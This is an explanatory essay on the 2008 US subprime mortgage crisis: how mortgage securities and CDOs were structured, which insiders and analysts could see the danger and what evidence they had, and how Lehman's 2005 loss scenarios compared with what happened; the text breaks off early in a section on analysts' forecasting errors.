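# Who saw the 2008 mortgage collapse coming from inside the industry, and what that shows about insiders and bubbles

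## How mortgage securities worked and how they failed

The US mortgage crisis began in 2007, when many borrowers with weak credit records stopped paying their home loans and the bonds built on those loans lost value. By September 2008 the losses had brought down the investment bank Lehman Brothers and set off the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. A few people in or near the mortgage business had recognised the danger beforehand, and some of them bet on a collapse, but many others with the same data carried on as before. In the popular version, the insiders knew the bonds were bad and sold them to everybody else. Testing that version requires understanding the bonds, because their design determined who lost money, when, and how suddenly.

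### From borrower to investor

The process starts when a household borrows to buy a house or borrows against one it already owns. If its credit record is weak, it gets a subprime mortgage, which carries a higher interest rate than borrowers with good records pay. More than three-quarters of the subprime loans made from 2003 to 2007 had a fixed rate for the first couple of years and a floating rate afterwards, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, part of a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Many borrowers qualified based only on the low initial payment and counted on taking out a new loan before the rate rose.

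A mortgage broker often brought the household and the lender together for a commission but put up none of the money. The lender decided whether to make the loan, funded it, usually with short-term borrowing, and soon sold it so that it could make another.

The buyer was typically an investment bank, which gathered a couple of thousand loans in a separate legal entity. That entity issued bonds, called mortgage-backed securities, and the borrowers' monthly payments went to the bondholders. Two companies that Congress had created, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had long issued such bonds on safer loans and guaranteed payment if borrowers defaulted. In 2005 and 2006, however, private firms issued more than half of all new mortgage-backed securities, and the holders of those bonds bore the risk of default themselves.

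Before selling its bonds, the bank paid a rating agency (Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch) to grade them on a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative grades. Many pension funds are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, so the grade largely determined who could buy them. Rating these bonds also became a large new business for the agencies. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that Moody's drew 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from rating products like these, compared with 32 percent from its traditional work on corporate bonds.

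A bond insurer might then promise, for a premium, to cover losses on the bond. These companies had started out insuring the debt of cities and towns. They held little capital, since many did not expect to pay claims, and the value of their promise depended on their own AAA rating. The investors at the end of the chain included pension funds, insurance companies, hedge funds and foreign banks.

American lenders were already selling their loans to outside investors in the 1950s, and the legal framework for the bonds dated from the early 1990s at the latest, according to *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, a 2012 study by the economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen. The boom brought far greater volume and many more borrowers with poor credit. By 2006 subprime loans made up about a fifth of new mortgage lending.

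The arrangement worked as long as house prices rose. Duca writes in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* that a borrower in trouble during those years could sell the house at a gain and repay the loan, or borrow more against the higher price. For example, a family might owe $190,000 on a house worth $200,000. If the price rises 10 percent, to $220,000, and the family falls behind, it can sell, repay the loan and keep some money. If the price instead falls 20 percent, to $160,000, a sale no longer covers the debt, no new lender will refinance it, and a foreclosure costs the bondholders at least $30,000 before legal fees, even though the family's income and loan are the same.

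### One pool of $100 million

Investors wanted safe bonds, but a pool of subprime loans is not safe, so banks divided the pool's payments into ranked slices called tranches. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first, while losses start with the bottom tranche.

Suppose a pool holds $100 million of subprime loans. The lowest tranche absorbs the first $5 million of losses, the middle tranche absorbs the next $15 million, and the top tranche absorbs the rest. Suppose also that a lender recovers half of what a borrower owes when it forecloses. A $4 million loss on the pool then means foreclosure on $8 million of loans.

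| Loss on the pool | Loans foreclosed | Lowest tranche ($5 million) | Middle tranche ($15 million) | Top tranche ($80 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 8 percent | loses $4 million | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| 12 percent | 24 percent | loses everything | loses $7 million, or 47 percent | loses nothing |
| 22 percent | 44 percent | loses everything | loses everything | loses $2 million, or 2.5 percent |

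These round numbers are realistic. *Collateral Damage*, a 2012 Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study by Cordell, Huang and Williams, found that the AAA bonds in subprime deals had an average cushion of 23 percent beneath them. Foote and colleagues cite a 2012 forecast of losses of about 22 percent for a group of subprime deals made up largely of loans from the second half of 2005.

So even a disastrous pool does little damage to the top tranche. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA-rated private mortgage bonds issued in 2006, a group that includes some backed by better loans than subprime. The AAA securities that collapsed came from a second round of the same procedure.

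### From middle tranches to CDOs

Top tranches sold easily, but the middle ones, often rated BBB, did not. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the report of the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, quotes a Credit Suisse banker on how his industry responded to the lack of buyers: "So we created the investor." The new investor was the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a second pool that bought mostly the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities and paid for them by issuing its own tranches. Rating agencies rated most of these new tranches AAA.

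A CDO built from the middle tranches of 100 pools like the one above would hold $1.5 billion in securities. If its lower tranches took the first $600 million of losses, or 40 percent of the CDO's value, a $900 million senior tranche would take the rest. That cushion looks generous, at twice what protects the top tranche of each original pool.

If every pool loses the same share, *L* percent, then for losses between 5 and 20 percent each middle tranche loses (*L* − 5)/15 of its value. That fraction is 40 percent when *L* is 11 and 100 percent when *L* is 20, so the senior tranche of the CDO loses nothing at a pool loss of 11 percent and loses everything at 20. In the three cases from the table, it loses nothing at 4 percent, $100 million (about 11 percent of its value) at 12 percent, and everything at 22 percent. At 22 percent, the top tranche of the original pool loses a fortieth of its value.

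The cushion is thin because each middle tranche covers only 15 points of pool losses, and 40 percent of that is 6 points. Once those 6 points are gone, each further point of loss on the mortgages wipes out a ninth of the senior tranche.

All this assumes that the pools fail together. If 20 of them lose 22 percent and the other 80 lose 4 percent, the CDO's holdings lose only 20 percent and its senior tranche is safe. The whole case for an AAA rating depended on the pools not failing together. Coval and colleagues show how much this matters with an example of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. If the bonds are pooled and two tranches are issued, the senior one fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1 percent if defaults are unrelated. If the bonds always default together, it is 10 percent, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond. Repackaging makes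 the result depend even more on defaults being unrelated. If they are, the junior tranche of the two-bond pool fails 19 percent of the time. But when it is combined with the junior tranche of a second such pool and the result is split into two tranches again, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6 percent of the time, which makes it safer than the original bonds.

The risks of mortgage bonds were closely related. Early CDOs had mixed mortgages with other assets, such as aircraft leases and mobile-home loans, but some of those did badly after 2000, so managers turned to mortgages instead. Cordell and colleagues add that each mortgage pool already contained loans from all over the country, because the rating agencies gave better ratings to pools with a wide geographic spread. As a result, pools from different banks were nearly identical. If one bank's pool had come mostly from the Northeast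 and another's from California, a CDO holding both would have gained some real protection.

Actual CDOs were more fragile than the example. On average, an 8 percent loss on the underlying subprime loans was enough to wipe out the BBB bonds. The consensus forecast in early 2007 was a loss of 3 to 5 percent, so losses of roughly twice the forecast would make a CDO built from such bonds worthless. The AAA bonds of the original pools could withstand losses of five to eight times the forecast. Cordell and colleagues count 727 CDOs of this type, issued between 1999 and 2007 for a total of $641 billion, and estimate write-downs of $420 billion. About nine in ten of the AAA-rated CDO tranches issued in 2006 suffered losses.

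Credit default swaps spread the damage further. In a swap, one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a particular bond suffers losses. It works like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the bond. This made it possible to build a CDO out of swaps, with no mortgages in it. The CDO collected premiums and owed money if the bonds named in the contracts went bad. The practice took off after July 2005, when the trade association for derivatives settled on a standard contract for mortgage securities. Swaps eventually made up $201 billion of CDO holdings. Because swaps let many CDOs refer to the same bonds, $64 billion of BBB-rated subprime bonds turned into $140 billion of CDO collateral, and losses could exceed anything the bonds alone would have produced.

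Much of this risk stayed within the industry. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found the greatest CDO losses at firms that had arranged the deals, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and at firms that had guaranteed them, such as the insurer AIG and the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA. These firms had kept or guaranteed the most senior tranches, which were the safest according to their own models.

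### The boom and the collapse, 2004 to 2008

House prices rose at double-digit annual rates for 27 months in a row, from early 2004 to March 2006, with a gain of 14.2 percent in 2005. By the second quarter of 2006, growth had slowed to an annual rate of less than 5 percent, after two years in which it had nearly always exceeded 8 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Housing Prices*. National prices peaked in July 2006 on the S&P/Case-Shiller index, a standard measure based on repeat sales of the same homes. A Federal Housing Finance Agency index, used in Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, peaked at the beginning of 2007.

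National averages hide large differences between cities. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) reports that house prices across 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by the end of 2011. In Los Angeles, prices rose by more than 170 percent and then fell by more than 40 percent, while in New York they fell by a little over 20 percent.

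Rising defaults were one of several warning signs before house prices peaked. Once prices fell, struggling borrowers could no longer avoid default by selling or refinancing. Falling prices explain the pattern of defaults much better than the jump in payments when opening rates expired. Many early accounts blamed that jump, but the evidence for this is weak. Foote and colleagues found that 84 percent of borrowers foreclosed on from 2007 through 2010 had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan. Among the subprime loans with a two-year opening rate that they compared, those from January 2007 had the worst default record, even though their rate did not rise when the two years ended.

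The lenders failed first, because they depended on short-term credit and needed buyers for their loans. In February 2007 New Century Financial, a leading subprime lender, reported unexpectedly large losses, and HSBC, the largest, increased the money it had set aside for bad loans. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, more than 25 subprime lenders went bankrupt in February and March. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed that summer. According to McGraw Hill's *Time Line of the Financial Crisis*, by mid-July one had lost more than 90 percent of its value and the other virtually all of its investors' capital. The Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012) gives exact dates for most of the failures.

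| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 to March 2006 | House prices rise at double-digit annual rates | FDIC |
| July 2006 | National house prices peak | FDIC |
| February and March 2007 | Wave of bankruptcies among subprime lenders | Council on Foreign Relations |
| April 2, 2007 | New Century files for bankruptcy | Minneapolis Fed |
| June 7, 2007 | Bear Stearns stops withdrawals from one of its mortgage funds | Minneapolis Fed |
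| July 31, 2007 | Bear Stearns liquidates two funds | Minneapolis Fed |
| March 2008 | JPMorgan Chase takes over Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve | FDIC |
| September 7, 2008 | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Minneapolis Fed |
| September 15, 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy; house prices are still falling, on the way to a total drop of more than 30 percent | FDIC |

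Between the first lender failures and Lehman's, the rating agencies downgraded mortgage and similar securities in growing numbers. They issued more than 8,000 downgrades in 2007, eight times as many as in 2006, and almost 40,000 more in the first three quarters of 2008.

Debt turned these losses into a panic. The FDIC notes that the big investment banks held as much as $40 of assets for every dollar of their own capital. At that ratio, a 2.5 percent fall in the value of the assets eliminates the capital. Much of the borrowed money was due within days and backed by mortgage securities. Creditors could not tell which firms held the worst bonds, and withdrawing from a doubtful firm was easier than investigating it. Lehman failed when its creditors refused to renew its loans. AIG had sold swaps on more than $440 billion of various bonds. A day after Lehman failed, AIG could not produce the collateral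 its customers demanded, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion.

### Bubbles and insiders

A bubble is a rise in prices that depends on buyers expecting further rises and that later reverses sharply. The economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller, whom the FDIC quotes, also emphasize buyers' beliefs that prices will keep rising and that anyone who waits will never be able to afford a house. Fraud and reckless lending often accompany bubbles but aren't part of the definition. The definition is awkward to apply because nobody can confirm a sharp reversal in advance, and economists were still arguing in early 2007 about whether housing was in a bubble.

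A core insider is someone who worked for a firm that made, packaged, rated, insured or sold mortgages or mortgage securities, such as a loan officer at New Century or an analyst at Moody's. An adjacent observer is a finance professional or economist who could read the market's data but did not earn a living from mortgages. Everyone else is an outsider, including most of the people who took out the loans. Some cases are borderline, such as the manager of a hedge fund that bought only mortgage bonds.

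Researchers define these groups differently, which affects their results. Foote and colleagues class the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, two of the biggest winners of the crisis, as outsiders because neither had much previous experience with mortgage investments. But both were professional investors with access to the same loan data as the banks, which makes them adjacent observers. The same economists describe insiders as the biggest losers, but they are mostly comparing the losses of whole companies, which are poor evidence of what any one employee believed.

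Cheng and colleagues studied individuals instead. They took midlevel managers from the attendance list of a large industry conference in 2006, including both investors in mortgage securities and issuers. They therefore count investors, who are victims in the popular story, among the people best placed to see the collapse coming. Their sample has no chief executives and was not meant to cover brokers or loan officers, who saw borrowers' applications firsthand.

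## What people inside the market could see

What people could see of the loans depended on their job in the mortgage chain. An appraiser saw one house at a time, a lender's auditor saw a few hundred files, and a bond investor saw a table of several thousand loans but none of the files. Some of what these people learned never left their firms and the rest was available to anyone who looked, but popular accounts tend to mix the two.

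### Appraisers and the price of one house

Lenders need an estimate of a house's value before they lend, because they may have to sell the house if the borrower defaults. Appraisers made these estimates for a fee, and lenders and brokers chose the appraiser. An estimate below the purchase price would probably end the deal and cost the loan officer a commission. Richard Bitner, a former subprime lender in Texas, told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, that lenders had little need to threaten appraisers openly, because they could easily replace one who could no longer reach the required values.

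An inflated appraisal makes a loan look safer than it is. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 against a house worth $180,000. If the appraiser puts the value at $200,000, the bond's documents show a loan for 90 percent of the house's value, with a $20,000 cushion that does not exist.

In December 2000 a group of appraisers began a petition to the Appraisal Subcommittee, the federal body that monitors how states license them. Dennis Black, an appraiser, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it eventually gathered 11,000 signatures. The signers accused lenders of blacklisting honest appraisers and giving the work to others who would hit the desired price. The 2013 blog post *Two Sentences that Explain the Crisis*, from New Economic Perspectives, argues that the commission's two sentences about the petition reveal more about the cause of the crisis than all the books on it combined.

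The public petition signed by 11,000 appraisers is good evidence that pressure to inflate values was common, but it doesn't show how many appraisals were too high, or by how much. Its early date also limits its use as a forecast. Someone who took the start of the petition as a sign of an imminent crash would have waited more than five years for prices to turn.

Other appraisers had more specific knowledge. Gary Crabtree (2010), who worked in Bakersfield, California, told the commission that a "very large" fraud ring was active there in 2005 and 2006, and that he had reported it to the FBI, the county prosecutor and two state agencies. He also took the story to the local newspaper. His evidence concerned only that ring, so he could not learn from it what lenders were doing in Florida or Ohio.

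### The FBI's 2004 warning

Chris Swecker, the FBI's assistant director for criminal investigations, said in 2004 that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic." According to CBS News' *FBI: Mortgage Fraud Rampant* (2004), lenders had filed more than 12,100 reports of suspicious activity in the first nine months of that year, compared with 4,220 in 2001. The bureau had 533 open investigations, up from 102.

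Swecker gave Congress more detail at a hearing that October (House Committee on Financial Services, *Mortgage Fraud and Its Impact on Mortgage Lenders*, 2004). He said that fraud was "pervasive and growing" and that 80 percent of reported losses involved industry insiders. The FBI counted lawyers, appraisers and real estate brokers as insiders, along with lenders' staff. Swecker said that fraud would put financial institutions at risk and hurt the stock market if it became systemic. In extreme cases, it could make a mortgage-backed security worthless.

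Swecker's warning reads very well in hindsight, but he was describing what would follow if fraud went unchecked, and he did not estimate how likely that was. He expected the damage to come from fraud losses and from investors who lost faith and demanded higher returns. His argument did not include a nationwide fall in house prices.

Swecker acknowledged that the numbers behind the warning were weak too. The industry expected to lend $2.5 trillion in 2004, so 12,100 reports in nine months works out at roughly one for every $150 million of loans. Much fraud went unreported. New Century and Ameriquest, two of the largest subprime lenders, fell outside the reporting system, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, had thousands of internal fraud referrals but passed on only a fraction of them.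 Reports rose 20-fold between 1996 and 2005, according to commission figures quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011). Some of that rise must reflect more lending and more diligent reporting, but nobody could say how much.

### Lenders' own audits

The lenders knew far more about their loans than the FBI did. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, owned a subprime lender called Long Beach Mortgage. In 2003 a team under the bank's general counsel reviewed 4,000 Long Beach loans that had piled up during a halt in sales to investors. About 950, fewer than a quarter, were fit to sell. Another 800 were unsaleable, and the rest had defects the company had to fix first, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. From 2004 to 2008 the federal regulator of savings banks identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the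 two companies, including poor appraisals and high error rates.

New Century had similar evidence. Its quality assurance department found severe errors in the loans it audited, and a senior executive recommended leaving these results out of the statistics the company used to track its loans. The company later closed the department. Its internal auditors then gave the loan production department an "unsatisfactory" rating in seven of nine reviews, and the head of the lending subsidiary cut the auditors' budget. At Ameriquest, the head of fraud investigations told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that fraudulent loans had been very common and that "no one was watching."

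All this was private, and it is some of the best evidence for the popular story. Managers at these companies had written proof that many loans broke the companies' own rules, but they could not easily learn whether their competitors were equally bad. A New Century auditor had good reason to expect trouble at New Century, but the problems there might only have meant that the company was badly run.

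### Clayton's reviews

A bank buying thousands of loans at a time could check some of them before it paid. Banks often hired an outside firm for this, and the biggest was Clayton Holdings of Connecticut. Its former president, Keith Johnson, put its market share at 50 to 70 percent. Because Clayton worked for almost every big Wall Street bank, its staff could compare many lenders, unlike a single lender's auditors.

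The bank chose the sample, generally 10 to 20 percent of a pool, according to *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010), a sworn account by a Clayton senior vice president. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the lender's underwriting guidelines, its rules on whom to lend to and how much. They gave a loan the top grade if it met the guidelines and the middle grade if it broke one but had a compensating strength, such as a high income. A loan that broke a guideline without such a strength failed. The bank then negotiated with the lender over the failed loans. It could refuse them or "waive" them in, which meant accepting them anyway.

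From January 2006 through June 2007, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans and failed 255,802 (28 percent), according to documents reported by HuffPost. The banks accepted 100,653 of the failed loans anyway.

| Bank | Reviewed loans that failed | Share of failed loans that the bank waived in | Waived loans as a share of all loans reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42 percent | 31 percent | 13 percent |
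| Deutsche Bank | 35 percent | 50 percent | 17 percent |
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 percent | 51 percent | 14 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | 23 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| UBS | 20 percent | 33 percent | 6 percent |
| All clients | 28 percent | 39 percent | 11 percent |

Only 54 percent of the loans met the guidelines outright. Johnson told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this pointed to "a quality control issue in the factory." He thought the banks accepted loans that didn't meet the guidelines because a lender would sell to someone else if they rejected too many of its loans.

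A failing grade is not a prediction of default. Beal explained that a loan could fail because its file contained no appraisal, or because the borrower's credit score was 640 when the lender required 650. Deutsche Bank's failure rate was probably high in part because it gave Clayton stricter instructions than other banks did. Clayton later wrote to the commission that its data were too inconsistent to compare clients, though HuffPost pointed out that the company had been trying to sell the service that produced the data.

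The loans outside the sample are harder to judge. Clayton saw only about a tenth of the loans, and the commission's chairman suggested at the hearing that banks might therefore have accepted as many as a million that Clayton would have failed. Beal agreed that one could say so. That estimate holds only if the samples were random, but some banks deliberately sent Clayton the loans that looked worst, so their remaining loans were presumably better.

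But rejection did not always keep a loan out of the market. Fremont, another subprime lender, kept putting a rejected loan into later pools until buyers had rejected it three times. If each buyer checks a random tenth of a pool, the chance that a bad loan lands in three samples in a row is one in a thousand.

The most damaging evidence is that banks used the results to bargain with lenders over the price of a pool but left them out of the documents for investors. Those documents typically said that a "substantial" number of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines and had compensating strengths. According to a later Justice Department statement of facts, Deutsche Bank identified high percentages of loans that broke the guidelines, accepted significant numbers of them anyway and knowingly sold bonds backed by them. A similar statement on the French bank Société Générale describes a 2006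 deal in which employees learned that many of the loans broke the guidelines without compensating strengths, and the bank did not tell investors. For particular deals, then, the popular story is right that people at the bank knew the loans were worse than the sales documents claimed.

Accounts differ on how much the rating agencies learned. Johnson testified that Clayton met Standard & Poor's in 2006 and Moody's and Fitch in 2007 to offer its tracking service. Johnson said all three liked it but declined because an agency that used it would have had to rate more strictly and would have lost business. Clayton replied that it had never shown the agencies client data and had held the meetings only to market its products. Either way, the agencies knew such data existed and rated the bonds without using it.

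### What investors received

Clayton's reports were secret, but investors had plenty of other data, which Foote and colleagues cite to dispute the idea that insiders kept buyers uninformed. The sales documents gave the distribution of credit scores and of loan size relative to house value, and many covered every loan individually. After the sale, issuers published monthly figures for each loan, including the balance, the interest rate and whether the borrower was behind. These were free, though most investors paid for a cleaned-up version from a company called LoanPerformance. A program called Intex contained the payment rules of each deal, so an investor could enter a guess about defaults and see what each tranche would receive.

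Lenders used a four-letter code to record whether they had verified a borrower's income and assets, taken the borrower's word, or not asked. SIVA, for example, meant "stated income, verified assets." So investors knew when they were buying undocumented loans.

The same was true of CDOs. The offer documents for Abacus, a notorious CDO that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2007, listed an identification number for every bond it referred to. An investor could use those numbers to look up the individual mortgages.

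Many investors may not have done this work. Guy Cecala, publisher of the trade publication *Inside Mortgage Finance*, told HuffPost that they bought "almost exclusively based on the rating." His account is consistent with the work of Foote and colleagues, who show what buyers could find out, whether or not they looked.

The data available to investors also did not look alarming for most of the boom. In 2007, after the housing market had begun to weaken, only about 10 percent of borrowers who had taken out loans in 2005 with little or no documentation were in serious trouble. Among borrowers with poor credit scores who had taken out loans before 2006, more than 80 percent had either repaid the loan or avoided falling seriously behind two years later.

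### False entries in the data

The data that investors received showed what lenders had not verified, but were less reliable about what lenders claimed to know. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin tested this in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015) by matching the data with credit bureau records on the same borrowers. Sometimes the data listed no second mortgage, but the credit file showed one on the same house. In other cases, the data described the house as the borrower's home, but the credit file placed the borrower elsewhere.

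Both errors hide risk from bondholders. If a buyer borrows $160,000 on a $200,000 house and secretly borrows the other $40,000, the bondholders believe the owner has a 20 percent stake when the owner has none. An owner who lives elsewhere can also walk away from a house more easily than a family that would have to move.

Piskorski and colleagues found false information about the borrower's stake in 7 to 14 percent of loans. These loans defaulted about 70 percent more often than similar loans. They appeared in bonds from all the reputable issuers, and pools with more false entries did not sell at a discount, which suggests that buyers didn't know about them.

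Griffin and Maturana, in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), searched property records for the same two problems and also compared each appraisal with a statistical estimate of the house's value. Nearly half the loans showed at least one sign of misreporting, and borrowers on those loans were about 50 percent more likely to fall seriously behind on payments.

The total is much higher in large part because of the appraisal check, which relies on statistical estimates of house values that can be wrong. Deutsche Bank used a similar method for a 2006 deal. According to the Justice Department, the computer's estimate was more than 15 percent below the stated value for 2,423 houses in that deal. But of the 569 houses for which the bank obtained a broker's opinion of the price, Clayton finally rated only 101, or 18 percent, as high risk. In three other deals the proportion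 ranged from 22 to 45 percent. The bank can still be faulted for putting 2,132 of the flagged loans into the deal without looking any further.

A hypothetical pool of loans shows roughly how much misreporting could have added to investors' losses. If 10 percent of accurately reported loans end in foreclosure and the lender recovers half of each debt, the loss is 5 percent. If a tenth of the loans contain false entries and those loans fail 70 percent more often, the loss rises to 5.35 percent. If half of the loans contain false entries and those loans fail 50 percent more often, it rises to 6.25 percent. A loss of 6.25 percent would be enough to reach the owners of the middle tranche in the previous section's example, but it is far below the losses of about 22 percent on loans from late 2005.

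This calculation leaves out the further harm that bad loans may have done by raising house prices. False paperwork gives people credit that they would not otherwise get, and their bids push up prices. In *Did Dubious Mortgage Origination Practices Distort House Prices?* (2016), Griffin and Maturana found that prices rose more, and later fell more, in ZIP codes where lenders with high rates of misreporting were most active. If that is right, misreporting helped to create the price boom, and was then exposed when the boom ended.

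### Missed payments and the ABX

The first clear sign that mortgages made in 2006 were different came from borrowers who missed payments almost immediately. A borrower who defaults that early still has the low opening rate and probably hasn't lost a job, so a likely explanation is that the loan was unaffordable or fraudulent from the start. Investors who had bought these mortgages could often make the lender buy them back, so lenders learned about the defaults quickly and had to find the cash.

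By December 2006, almost 17 percent of New Century's loans were going into default within three months, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The company's managers and the banks returning the loans saw this first. Monthly reports showed bondholders the missed payments in their own pools, but not the total that one lender had to buy back. Foote and colleagues found that failure rates rose at about the same time for every kind of risky loan they examined, including loans with no down payment and loans to people with poor credit scores. That pattern fits a common cause, such as house prices, better than a defect in one product.

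However, early defaults were a late warning, because a loan made in the summer of 2006 could not show three months of missed payments until the fall, after national home prices had peaked in July.

From January 2006, subprime risk also had a public price. The ABX was a family of indexes based on credit default swaps on 20 large subprime deals, with a separate index for each of five ratings and a new series every six months. An index started close to 100 and fell when protection against losses became more expensive. Even people who owned no mortgage bonds could follow the indexes daily and see how risky traders thought the bonds were.

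Investors were not very worried for most of 2006, and even the index for the lowest-rated mortgage bonds stayed near 100. The January 2007 series of that index opened in the high 90s but was trading in the 60s by the end of February, as lenders began to fail.

The deals in the first ABX series eventually lost about 22 percent, nearly three times what it took to wipe out a typical BBB-rated subprime bond. Yet for months, traders with access to the loan data valued bonds that would turn out to be nearly worthless at close to full price. People who already expected a crash could use the ABX to see when others had begun to agree, but until late 2006 its prices mostly reassured everyone else.

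### From bad loans to falling house prices

A reviewer who found a false pay stub in 2005 had learned something important about one loan, but would have needed several other pieces of information to conclude that house prices would fall across the country. Much of what Clayton or New Century knew did not provide that information.

The same complaints had come up before. Foote and colleagues quote a mortgage journalist who wrote in 1990 that lenders were approving poorly documented loans because they could sell them to "unsuspecting investors." Fannie Mae reported in the same year that 30 to 35 percent of the loans it insured had little or no documentation. No national collapse like that of 2007 followed. If people find bad loans both in years that lead to a crash and in years that do not, finding them is weak evidence that a crash is coming. A sharp increase in bad loans would be stronger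 evidence, but an appraiser or a single lender's auditor could not measure it nationally.

Rising prices also hid the damage, because a bad loan that ended in a sale or refinancing appeared in the data as a success. The files could show that a pool would do badly if prices stopped rising, but not when they would stop.

The evidence on prices was public. A Federal Reserve study from 2005 found that the cost of owning a house, relative to renting, had risen far above its usual level. That March the chief economist of the FDIC, Richard Brown, warned of "a credit-induced boom in housing" that could end in a bust if credit or the economy weakened. In September thousands of lenders, bankers and investors met at an industry conference in Boca Raton, Florida, where panelists asked whether prices had overheated and whether CDOs were distorting the market. But the Federal Reserve's policymakers had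 heard five presentations on housing in June and could not agree whether prices were too high.

To see the whole danger, someone had to judge that house prices were likely to fall in many cities at once, then estimate how many more borrowers would default as a result. Banks' analysts had models for estimating those defaults. The private evidence from lenders and Clayton mattered here because it implied that borrowers had less equity in their houses than the data indicated and would default sooner. The next step was to work out how the losses would affect each tranche, since a few extra points of loss could destroy a CDO. To foresee a banking crisis as well as a bad year for bondholders, someone also had to know which firms had kept the senior CDO tranches and how much those firms had borrowed.

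The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that leaders in finance and government had ignored the warnings. The evidence supports that judgment about loan quality, but the warnings about house prices were public, and well-informed people disagreed about them.

Keith Johnson saw more of the mortgage chain than most because he ran a subprime lender and then a firm that reviewed loans for almost every large bank. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he helped to manage the lender, Long Beach, from 2003, served as its acting president for about nine months in 2005, and moved to the review firm, Clayton, in May 2006. Neither job would have shown him how much of the CDO risk Citigroup and AIG had kept.

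## Why most analysts knew the risk but did not expect the crash

Research analysts at the investment banks could estimate how much a whole pool of mortgages would lose if house prices fell, which an appraiser or a loan reviewer could not do. They wrote for bond investors, and they had data on individual loans and software that traced losses through the tranches. On August 15, 2005, almost a year before national prices peaked, Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu of Lehman Brothers published loss estimates for a pool of new subprime loans under five paths for house prices. Their worst case was close to what happened, but they gave it a probability of only 5 percent.

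### Lehman's five scenarios

Foote and colleagues reproduce the estimates.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11 percent a year for the life of the pool | 15 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8 percent a year for the life of the pool | 15 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Base | Growth slows to 5 percent a year by the end of 2005 | 50 percent | 5.6 percent |
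| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5 percent a year | 15 percent | 11.1 percent |
| Meltdown | Fall 5 percent a year for three years, then rise 5 percent a year | 5 percent | 17.1 percent |

Each loss is a conditional forecast, which means a forecast of what follows if something else happens. An unconditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen, and it also needs the probabilities. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives the expected loss:

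0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0 percent

The conditional forecasts were good. Over the next three years, house prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. The later estimate put losses on such loans at about 22 percent, somewhat worse than Lehman's 17.1 percent. The unconditional forecast was too low by a factor of almost four.

One crash cannot prove that 5 percent was the wrong probability, because events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen. The next table shows how much depended on that number by raising the probability of a meltdown and shrinking the other four probabilities in proportion. It applies the losses to the example from the first section, where the middle tranche absorbs pool losses between 5 and 20 percent and the senior tranche of the CDO starts to lose money when the pools lose 11 percent.

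| Probability of a meltdown | Expected loss on the pool | Expected loss on the middle tranche | Expected loss on the senior CDO tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (Lehman) | 6.0 percent | 12 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 25 percent | 8.3 percent | 27 percent | 17 percent |
| 50 percent | 11.3 percent | 45 percent | 34 percent |

Raising the chance of a meltdown from 5 to 50 percent less than doubles the expected loss on the pool, but it multiplies the expected loss on the senior CDO tranche by more than nine. The chance of a meltdown was therefore almost all that mattered to the owner of a senior CDO tranche, while someone who owned whole loans could get by with a rough estimate of it.

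Cordell and colleagues found that an 8 percent loss on the loans was enough, on average, to wipe out the BBB bonds that went into CDOs. Losses in Lehman's pessimistic and meltdown scenarios both exceeded that level, and Lehman gave the two scenarios a combined probability of 20 percent. A reader who accepted Lehman's numbers should therefore have concluded that a CDO built from such bonds had about one chance in five of becoming worthless, even though most of its tranches were rated AAA. House prices did not have to fall for this to happen, since three flat years would have been enough.

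### What analysts at other banks wrote

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, a 2008 study by four Federal Reserve economists, divided the possible error into two parts. If *f* stands for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time, then

*df/dt* = *df/dp* × *dp/dt*

The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by how fast those prices change. An analyst could have misjudged either factor.

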